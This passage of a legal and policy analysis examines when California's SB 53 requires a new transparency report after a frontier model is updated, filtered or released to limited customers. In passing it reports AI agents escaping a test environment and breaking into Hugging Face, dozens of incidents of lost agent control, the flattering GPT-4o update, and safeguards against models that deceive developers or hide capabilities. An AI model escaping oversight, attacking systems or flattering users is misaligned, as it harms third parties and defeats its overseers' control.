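The detailed findings had changed, though. In November, Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable information" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In February, it found that the new model in Deep Think mode could provide "highly accurate and actionable information", though its instructions for critical stages were still not novel or complete enough to reach the critical level. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27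 on a scale adjusted for human performance. The new model also had greater cyber capabilities and solved three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently.

A reader of the November card on 12 February would not have known any of this. If a modification that makes the last report this outdated is substantial, SB 53 required Google to publish the new information when subscribers got access. But SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", and Google may have had unpublished legal grounds for its timing. Mowshowitz called the delay unacceptable but did not allege a breach of SB 53.

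Two months later, Google adopted a framework with its own test for a "substantial modification". After each completed round of post-training, Google DeepMind compares the model with the last version that had a full assessment. It looks for meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and asks whether these could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. A change like the one from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro should therefore prompt a check. A scaffold-only upgrade would not, because it involves no post-training, although Google may have tested similar scaffolds earlier.

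### Prompts and filters

Safeguards, too, can be trained into a model's weights or added around them. Google describes safety filters and conditional system instructions as "out-of-model mitigations". Its model card for Gemini 3 Pro likewise lists safety filtering as a "product-level" measure, alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The narrow reading therefore matches a distinction that engineers already make, though a company's vocabulary doesn't bind a court.

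Suppose a filter blocks 950 of every 1,000 dangerous requests about biology, and the model answers any that get through. The filter also blocks many harmless questions from students, so the developer loosens it, and it now blocks only 600 of the dangerous requests. The number of dangerous answers rises eightfold, from 50 to 400, even though the model's knowledge of biology hasn't changed.

Such a change in risk can be substantial even though the model's capabilities have not changed. The report rule doesn't mention capabilities. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" may contribute to, and safeguards affect what happens during use. Someone who relied on the old report would badly misjudge how often the biology model gives dangerous answers.

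But a report is due only if the developer has also modified the model. Fine-tuning the model to refuse less, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber, would count as modifying it, while loosening a separate filter probably would not. Both changes could have the same effect on users, yet only fine-tuning would require a new report. This is the least attractive result of the narrow reading, and probably the best argument for a court to adopt the broad one.

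The broad reading also has an awkward result when a developer makes a model safer. A company might discover that users can get nerve-agent recipes from its model and that a new filter would stop them. If the filter counts as a substantial modification, the company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the filtered version. A short addendum might satisfy the rule, but a law meant to reduce catastrophic risk should not give a company any reason to delay a fix. A court could avoid this by treating only changes that increase risk as substantial, but SB 53 contains no such limit.

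System prompts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer might remove a sentence that tells the model not to write working attacks on computer systems. This would make little difference with some models, because they are trained to refuse anyway, but with others it could remove the main protection. The narrow reading excludes both cases because the prompt is an input. The broad reading would require the developer to test the model with the old and new prompts to find out whether the change was substantial.

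Google's test also excludes most such changes. Under the framework, a modification is substantial only if it adds capabilities or improves performance, so weakening a filter on an otherwise identical model would not qualify. Google DeepMind deals with safeguards separately. It may update its assessment of the remaining risk after deployment, for example when it learns of incidents, but the framework does not commit it to publishing the updated assessment.

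If a large developer's framework promises a particular safeguard, such as a filter, the developer must keep that safeguard or publicly change the framework. A developer that removes its filters also cannot keep repeating its old description of them, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### One model in guarded and less guarded forms

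A developer may offer the same underlying model in two forms at once, with strong safeguards for the public and weaker ones for selected customers, as Anthropic does with its Fable and Mythos models. Security researchers may need a model that will examine a real attack, which general users rarely need.

If the weights are identical, the narrow reading treats the two forms as one frontier model. A single report can cover both, but it must not describe only the safer form. The required summaries concern the model and the steps the developer took to manage its risks, and those steps differ between the two groups of users. An accurate assessment of the public form could still leave out the people with access to the most dangerous abilities.

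The answer is less clear if the developer releases the less guarded form several months later. On the narrow reading, the developer has already deployed the model, so it owes no new report. Giving the second form a new name wouldn't matter, because that doesn't change the weights. On the broad reading, the weaker safeguards make it a modified version, and the developer would have to decide whether the difference is substantial. Checks on who may use it would count in the developer's favor.

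The list of basic items in the report doesn't help much in deciding whether a change counts as a modification. A developer must disclose "generally applicable" restrictions on use, and an exception for a few approved customers may leave those restrictions unchanged. The list of intended uses is more likely to become incomplete, for instance if the first report mentions only writing and office work and the second form of the model is for testing network defenses. But an incomplete list does not by itself mean that a new report is due.

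If the developer trained the less guarded form further, the analysis would change, because the developer would have modified the weights. Customers usually cannot see whether this has happened. The developer could state in the card whether the two forms share weights and which safeguards differ, but SB 53 doesn't require it to disclose either.

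## Do silent updates, previews and limited releases escape the duty?

Customers reach a model by name, and the developer can replace the weights behind that name at any time. Some names refer to one fixed version, while others are aliases that the developer redirects from one version to the next. According to its *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI introduced the alias chat-latest on 5 May 2026 for the Instant model then in ChatGPT, and updated it five times by 24 November. The November entry doesn't describe what changed. OpenAI lists no dated version of chat-latest, so customers who prefer an earlier version can't stay on it. Google switches its "latest" aliases with every new release, and promises two weeks' notice only for changes that might break customers' software. Google says its stable models "usually" don't change.

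Under SB 53, a developer owes a report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a model, whether or not it announces the modification. To deploy a model is to make it available to a third party, and replacing the weights behind an existing name does that, because nobody outside the company could use the new weights before the switch. A developer could argue that this isn't deployment because customers already had the product, but the rule on modified versions is most useful for updates to a running service, as with GPT-5.5 Instant. Because the report is public and includes a release date, a developer can't comply with the law and keep a substantial update secret.

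### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known silent update predates SB 53. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

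The update involved new post-training, like the five major updates OpenAI had made to the model since May 2024. It combined several changes, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and launched anyway. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

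It isn't clear that this update would have required a report under SB 53, even if GPT-4o was above the computing threshold. OpenAI had certainly modified the model, but flattery is outside the definition of catastrophic risk, and the seven basic items in a report probably stayed the same. The timing is more worrying, because SB 53 requires a report before or at deployment, and OpenAI learned how much the model had changed only after millions of people were using it. If the unnoticed change had been a greater willingness to help with weapons, restoring the old version four days later would not have made up for the missing report.

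At the time, OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". After the rollback, it promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT. It has mostly done so since, sometimes very briefly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) covered a 10 February update to GPT-5.2 Instant that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called "Not a huge change". Readers can't tell from an announcement like this whether the last report still describes the model accurately.

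### What users noticed in 2026

Users of Anthropic's Claude spent several weeks in the spring of 2026 trying to work out why it seemed worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described them comparing anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts, and quoted a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who no longer trusted Claude with complex engineering. Anthropic later explained that on 4 March it had lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium, because the high setting could be so slow that the screen seemed frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April. The setting affects how much the model reasons before it answers but does not change the weights, so Anthropic had not modified the model on the narrow reading of that term.

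Similarly, a faulty update the previous August to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 lowered the quality of some answers for 56.5 hours. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) noted that Anthropic had emphasized that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. A developer that keeps to this policy makes no silent updates to weights, although customers have to take its word for it.

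Companies can make this easier for customers with very little effort. When OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster in February, it said in its changelog that the weights were unchanged. In September it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures, and advised customers who used images to rerun their tests. OpenAI didn't mention the weights in that entry, so a reader can't tell whether it had modified the models or only the software that prepares images for them.

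### How outsiders detect a change

Researchers have developed cheap ways to check whether a model behind an API has changed. One method uses the probabilities that a model calculates for each possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. These vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together, so a single comparison can't show whether the model has changed.

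In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) deal with the fluctuations by averaging. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this many times. Later they do the same again and compare each token's average log probability in the two periods. To judge whether a difference could be chance, they pool all the results, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and count how often those groups differ by at least as much as the two periods did.

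The test of the log-probability method used 290 copies of five small open-weight models, each altered by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. The method scored 0.915 for how reliably it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Repeatedly asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing longer samples of text scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the text samples. The log-probability method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though a lighter form that trains only a small set of added weights was harder to detect.

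The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve particular models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and one was on xAI's 14. When they asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and the hosting company Fireworks AI didn't reply, and two other hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details. Without confirmation, nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 were changes to a model.

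*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model from its answers alone. The method avoids log probabilities because only 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. It relies on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token each time it receives the same input. For a few inputs, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, so the answer varies. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and one of the two answers then disappears.

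On altered copies of nine small models, this method scored 0.9 at a cost of about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. At the same cost, the best competing method that also used only answers scored 0.61. In a live trial, the team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

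These methods are weakest on the models that matter most for SB 53. According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities and doesn't let customers set the temperature, so neither method works on it as designed. The live trial of the newer method also covered only inexpensive endpoints. In the earlier study, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, which a hosting company can alter without the developer's involvement. A host that has never trained a frontier model isn't a frontier developer, so it doesn't have to report the change.

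Detecting a change doesn't show that it is substantial. A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect updates no user would notice, as well as new hardware or server software. On one endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts between text and tokens. Finding out whether an old report still holds requires testing what the changed model can do, for instance by repeating the report's cyberattack tests. That is expensive, and a cheap test for changes is useful mainly for deciding when to do it. Finding no change doesn't prove that the model is the same, because a provider could recognize the monitoring requests and answer them consistently while changing the model used for other requests.

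### Hypothetical 5: Five small updates add up

Suppose a developer publishes a report in which its model scores 50 points on a cybersecurity test. The developer's frontier AI framework treats an update as substantial if it raises that score by at least 10 points. The developer then makes five updates in a year, each raising the score by 3 points, and publishes no new report.

| Update | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last published report |
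|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 62 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 65 | 3 | 15 |

If the developer compares each version with the one before, no update reaches 10 points, and it could keep making such updates indefinitely without a report. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, the fourth update requires a report. If it had published that report, the baseline would have moved to 62 and the fifth update would not have required one.

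The law's purpose favors using the last published report as the baseline, but SB 53 doesn't specify one. The developer's best argument rests on the word "existing" in "existing frontier model". On the day of the fourth update, the model in service is the one that scores 59, and customers may no longer have access to the original. "Modification" also most naturally means a single act, and each of these updates was small.

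But "existing" may only distinguish an older model from a "new" one, and the original still exists after the developer stops offering it. The version that scores 62 is a modified version of both the original and its immediate predecessor, and the report rule does not limit the comparison to the latest update. The phrase "substantially modified enough" in the framework rule, as reproduced by AGORA, supports this reading because it describes the condition a model has reached, which fits cumulative changes better than a single update.

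The last published report is therefore the better baseline, and Meta already uses it for computing power. Google DeepMind instead compares a model with the last version that had a full assessment, which will usually be the version in the last published report. But suppose the developer in the example carries out a full assessment after the third update and doesn't publish the results. Under Google DeepMind's approach, the baseline would rise to 59 and the fourth update would add only 3 points, while the last published report would still give a score of 50.

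A fixed number of points has other weaknesses, whichever baseline the developer uses. A model that scores 92 out of 100 can't gain 10 points, however much better it becomes at attacking computers. Five updates could also improve five different abilities by 9 points each, and no ability would meet the criterion, even though a cyberattack may require all five.

### What counts as deploying a model

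A new or substantially modified model needs no report until the developer deploys it. SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

Internal use doesn't count as deployment, because a company's own staff are not third parties. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card. It announced the model on 7 April. In those six weeks, SB 53 required no transparency report, only the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send the state. Whether a sister company counts as a third party is less certain. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward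 a developer's total but doesn't mention affiliates in its definition of "deploy".

The exclusion clearly covers testing by outside evaluators. A developer can give a government institute or a nonprofit like METR access for weeks before release without publishing anything. This is sensible because a report must summarize the results of assessments, and outsiders often need access to the model to carry them out.

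Other cases depend on whose purpose counts. The exclusion refers to the purpose of "making" the model available, so the developer's reason for giving access matters more than each user's reason for wanting it. A court would still look at the facts rather than simply accept the developer's label. It might ask whether the developer collected and used the results, how long access lasted, how many people had it, and whether they paid. The developer can have other purposes too, because evaluation or development only has to be the "primary" one.

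On some public leaderboards, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A developer can enter an unreleased model under a code name. Many visitors just want a free answer, but the developer mainly wants the votes, so a short anonymous trial probably isn't a deployment. That argument gets weaker the longer the model stays up. If the developer has all the votes it needs and leaves the model there for publicity, evaluation is no longer the main purpose.

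Small trials that companies run inside their own products are similar. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of ChatGPT users and compares their ratings and preferences with those for the current version. Those users are doing ordinary work and may not know they have a different model. A brief trial with a small share of users still looks like evaluation, but one that includes half of all users for three months looks like a release.

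The exclusion for "evaluating" a model probably doesn't cover free trials. A customer who tries a model before buying it is evaluating it in the ordinary sense, but the exclusion puts "evaluating" next to "developing", which suggests tests that help people build or assess the model. A free trial exists mainly to sell the model. If free trials were excluded, a developer could offer every new model as one and publish nothing for months.

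### "Experimental" releases and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, six months before Newsom signed SB 53. PauseAI, which campaigned against Google over this release, published a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that dates free public access to the "experimental" version to 25 March. Google published no information about safety testing that day. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that Google's announcement didn't contain the word "safety".

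On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that Google had tested the model before release and described a card as "forthcoming". Google published the six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. By then the model was available in a "preview" version, which PauseAI described as essentially the same as the experimental one. Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April, without naming them, and published a longer report in late June.

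The dispute at the time was about voluntary pledges. In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new public releases that were more powerful than the industry's current frontier, and it made similar promises in Seoul in 2024. Fortune reported that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

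Under SB 53, Google could have argued that it released the experimental version mainly to evaluate it. Its documentation gives some support for this, since it says experimental models are released "to gather feedback" and are typically unsuitable for production. But the same sentence gives a second purpose, getting Google's latest updates to developers quickly. Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro without paying or completing a test, and Google was promoting it as the leader on common benchmarks. A court would probably have treated 25 March as the date of deployment, which would have made a card published on 16 April three weeks late. These facts don't establish whether the model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

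The label "preview" offers even less protection. Google says customers may use preview models in production, usually with billing, so these models are plainly available for use. Google has also left models in preview for a long time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been available since February, but Google's model list still gave it an address ending in "preview" after the first Gemini 4 model had come out.

Nolan reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That explanation wouldn't work under SB 53, which counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training took enough computing power, even if the same company sells a better one.

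### Access for selected customers

A limited release is still a deployment if the selected customers mainly use the model for their own work. SB 53 refers to "a third party", so one outside customer is enough and the public need not have access. Its definition is broader in this respect than the one that British lawmakers proposed.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but decided not to make it generally available because of the large increase in capabilities. It instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*,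 a page on an independent site about Claude, reported that the partners were 12 founding organizations and roughly 40 operators of critical infrastructure, and that their price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

These partners were using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in software. Anthropic also planned to use what it learned for later models and their safeguards, but that looks like a secondary purpose, particularly if partners were paying. The release was therefore probably a deployment, with a report due by 7 April. Anthropic published a system card that day. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the card was 244 pages long and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling generally. Anthropic says the card includes tests under the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53. Anthropic may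 have published the card voluntarily, but it did so by the date the law would have required.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's restricted models. OpenAI deployed GPT-5.5-Cyber when it gave vetted security teams the model for security work, so the variant probably needed a report. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to approved organizations for their own internal research on 8 September 2026, and access was free until 5 October. SB 53 covers models made available "for use", whether or not the developer charges for them. If GPT-Rosalind is a frontier model, and either new or substantially modified, OpenAI owed a report by the first day an organization could use it for research.

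Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to classify. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), ranked it first on its index on 28 October, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Google had then opened Carbon only to selected users. Artificial Analysis had access to evaluate the model, and the exclusion covers that. Whether a report was already due depends on the other users. If Google had chosen them mainly to report faults, it could wait for the wider release before publishing. If they were free to use Carbon for ordinary work, a report was due when the first of them got access, and a card published at the general release would have been too late.

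A developer that has deployed a model to a few customers and published a report doesn't have to publish another when it releases the same model to everyone, because the model is no longer new and hasn't been modified. But the risks may be quite different with millions of users than with 50 vetted companies. If the first report relied on vetting as a safeguard, it would then describe a safeguard that was no longer in place.

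## What stops a developer from avoiding a new report?

A developer can try to avoid a new transparency report by splitting further training into many small updates, putting a new ability into a scaffold, or giving the changed model to selected customers and calling the release a test. On the better reading of SB 53, the scaffold needs no report, but the small updates and the limited release often do. A developer that skips a required report is relying on nobody noticing, or on nobody being able to prove that the change was substantial.

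### Who can sue

Only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's civil penalty, so a customer or safety group that spots a missing report can do little under the Act except complain to that office. The maximum penalty is $1 million "per violation", and the Act does not specify whether a report that is 60 days late counts as one violation or 60. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, that the penalty does little to deter companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic. The article puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion and Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

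California's Unfair Competition Law may offer another way to enforce SB 53. It prohibits unlawful business practices, and courts have long let plaintiffs use a breach of another statute as the unlawful practice. SB 53 also states that it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law".

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law on 16 November 2026. The suit concerns a July cyberattack in which hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant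 for every violation it proves.

That is far less than $1 million, but California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each victim, in which case 400 victims would bring the total to $1 million. This route might also apply to smaller frontier developers, which must publish reports but face no fine under SB 53. A small developer could argue that the Legislature deliberately penalized only large ones, and that a court should not use a general law to undo that choice.

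Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they can't collect civil penalties and must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Four advocacy groups filed such a suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which agents acted outside human control. A group suing over a missing transparency report would have trouble showing such a loss, but a business that bought a model in reliance on an outdated report would have a better case.

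### What the Attorney General would have to prove

If a large developer updated a model and published no new report, the Attorney General would have to show four things to prove a violation: that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, that the developer modified it, that outsiders got the modified version, and that the modification was substantial. In an ordinary civil case, that means showing that each is more likely true than not.

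Most of this is in the company's own records. Training logs record how much computing power the developer used, and deployment logs record when each version went into service. The public rarely sees either, but the Attorney General can demand them before filing a suit. Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September as part of the Hugging Face investigation. His office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Subpoenas can give investigators information that a company has not published. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

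Proving that the change was substantial would be harder. The most direct method is to show where the last published report no longer describes the model. If the developer tested the March update and found that the model's success rate on cyberattack tasks had risen from 30 to 55 percent, those results would be strong evidence. If it ran no tests, the state would need experts to compare the two versions, and the old one might be gone. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of a redacted document for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep old weights or test results.

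A developer could therefore make the state's job harder by not testing its updates. This is risky because the developer would then have little evidence for its claim that the old report was still accurate. A judge might also question why a company with a large safety team chose not to test them.

A precise criterion in the developer's framework would make it easier for whichever side is right to prove its case. Suppose the framework promises a new report after a 10-point gain on a named test. If the developer's test log shows such a gain and the developer published no report, the state can allege a breach without arguing about the word "substantially". Otherwise, the developer can use the log as dated evidence that it applied its published method.

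Precise criteria also make accusations easier. Gallagher describes a limit in xAI's August 2025 framework that barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but outsiders could see the conflict at once because the framework set a numerical limit.

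### Where the evidence would come from

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to begin with press reports, employee tips, or the Attorney General's own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* notes that the law also lacks independent audits, a dedicated regulator, and any requirement to keep checking a model for changes in its behavior. Of these, the missing requirement to keep checking matters most for updates, because regular retesting would give developers a record of when their models changed.

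Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has changed and ask the company about it. The Midas Project did this after Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. This conflicts with Google's later description of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model behind the upgrade. Asking puts the company's position on record, and SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements gives it a reason to answer carefully. But The Midas Project asked because Google had advertised a large jump in a benchmark score, and outsiders would not have that reason to ask about an update released without any scores.

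Outside researchers can find out more when a company gives them access, but the company sets the terms. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the review covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

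Employees are probably the best source of information, because they know which versions went into service and what the tests found. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General about a suspected violation of the Act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law but need not show that anyone was in danger, so a failure to publish a required report is enough. If the employee is dismissed and shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

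SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who fine-tuned the model, or a product manager who decided not to announce the update, may fall outside it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes. "Illusion" is too strong a word for this kind of tip, because an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees generally when they report legal violations. SB 53 expressly preserves that law for those who are not covered employees, but contractors are in a weaker position.

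### Who could clarify the phrase

No California agency has the power to issue a binding definition of "substantially modified". The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations under SB 53, but only to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's. The Legislature removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power from the bill, but that power might not have helped much, because it concerned who must report and not when.

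The Department of Technology's yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027, covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It could affect the release trigger indirectly, because the counting rule is part of the definition of a frontier model. If the Legislature enacted a clearer list of modifications in that definition, lawyers could cite it.

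The Attorney General could publish informal guidance on which updates the office considers substantial. Companies would probably follow it, since the same office decides whether to sue, but a court could disagree with it. A court could also interpret the term in a lawsuit, but a settlement would create no precedent, and a trial judge's ruling would not bind other courts. That would require a ruling on appeal, which could take years.

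California could make progress more quickly through companies' frameworks. Ziosi lists how much detail frameworks should contain as one of the choices the state faces early in implementation. The Attorney General could tell companies that a framework is incomplete unless it gives a usable account of how they classify updates. This would let the public see and compare the definitions companies are using, though it would not define "substantially modified."

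Audits might help to enforce those definitions. Before passing SB 53, the Legislature removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. In 2026 it passed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a state-recognized framework for AI auditing, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed its criterion, but as Gallagher argues, auditing achieves little if the standard requires little. For example, a company that promises only that it "may" reassess an updated model would pass whether or not it did so.

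### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation of a breach of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own framework in its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nobody alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish a report at release, because it had published a system card with the model.

The framework was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It calls for safeguards against misalignment in models rated High for cybersecurity, in case they deceive their developers, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. OpenAI had given the model that rating as a precaution, and wrote in the card's introduction that the rating meant "activating the associated safeguards". According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged later in the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

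Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the card to clarify that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex did not demonstrate such autonomy.

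This defense works only if autonomy is a condition for the safeguards and the model lacked it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, disputed the first point and wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reported that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another writer on AI, reached the same conclusion. On the second point, OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

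OpenAI handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. But it treated the lack of demonstrated autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards, even though it could not rule out autonomy either. The framework may permit this, but the inconsistency makes OpenAI's reading look convenient.

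The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law and could not confirm or deny any investigation. A lawsuit would also have raised the question of which document was OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February. OpenAI did not publish its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates for that purpose, until 28 May. If the Preparedness Framework had that status in February, its promises were enforceable. If OpenAI had no SB 53 framework at the time, it lacked a document that the law had required since 1 January.

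The argument returned in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model carried out the Hugging Face attack, apparently working for days without human direction. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the attacking model clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. His question is fair for the July models, but the attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

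The attack also led to a new dispute about the wording of OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought the July models had reached that level. Johnston noted that OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the attack might not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. In September it described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical, which implies that it had not rated the July models that high.

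A developer that writes an ambiguous rule gets to interpret it first, usually just as a product is ready for release. Critics can object, but by then the model is already on sale. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. A framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning fits because the developer wrote the rule and could have chosen clearer words. OpenAI could also have rewritten the provision openly.

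This kind of ambiguity is less useful for avoiding a transparency report, because the duty to report on a modified model comes from the statute. The duty disputed in February existed only in the framework, so a favorable interpretation could settle the dispute.

### The record since January 2026

Large developers have usually published a card for models they promoted as new. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5.5, Google for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also published cards for some updates that kept an old name, including the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna.

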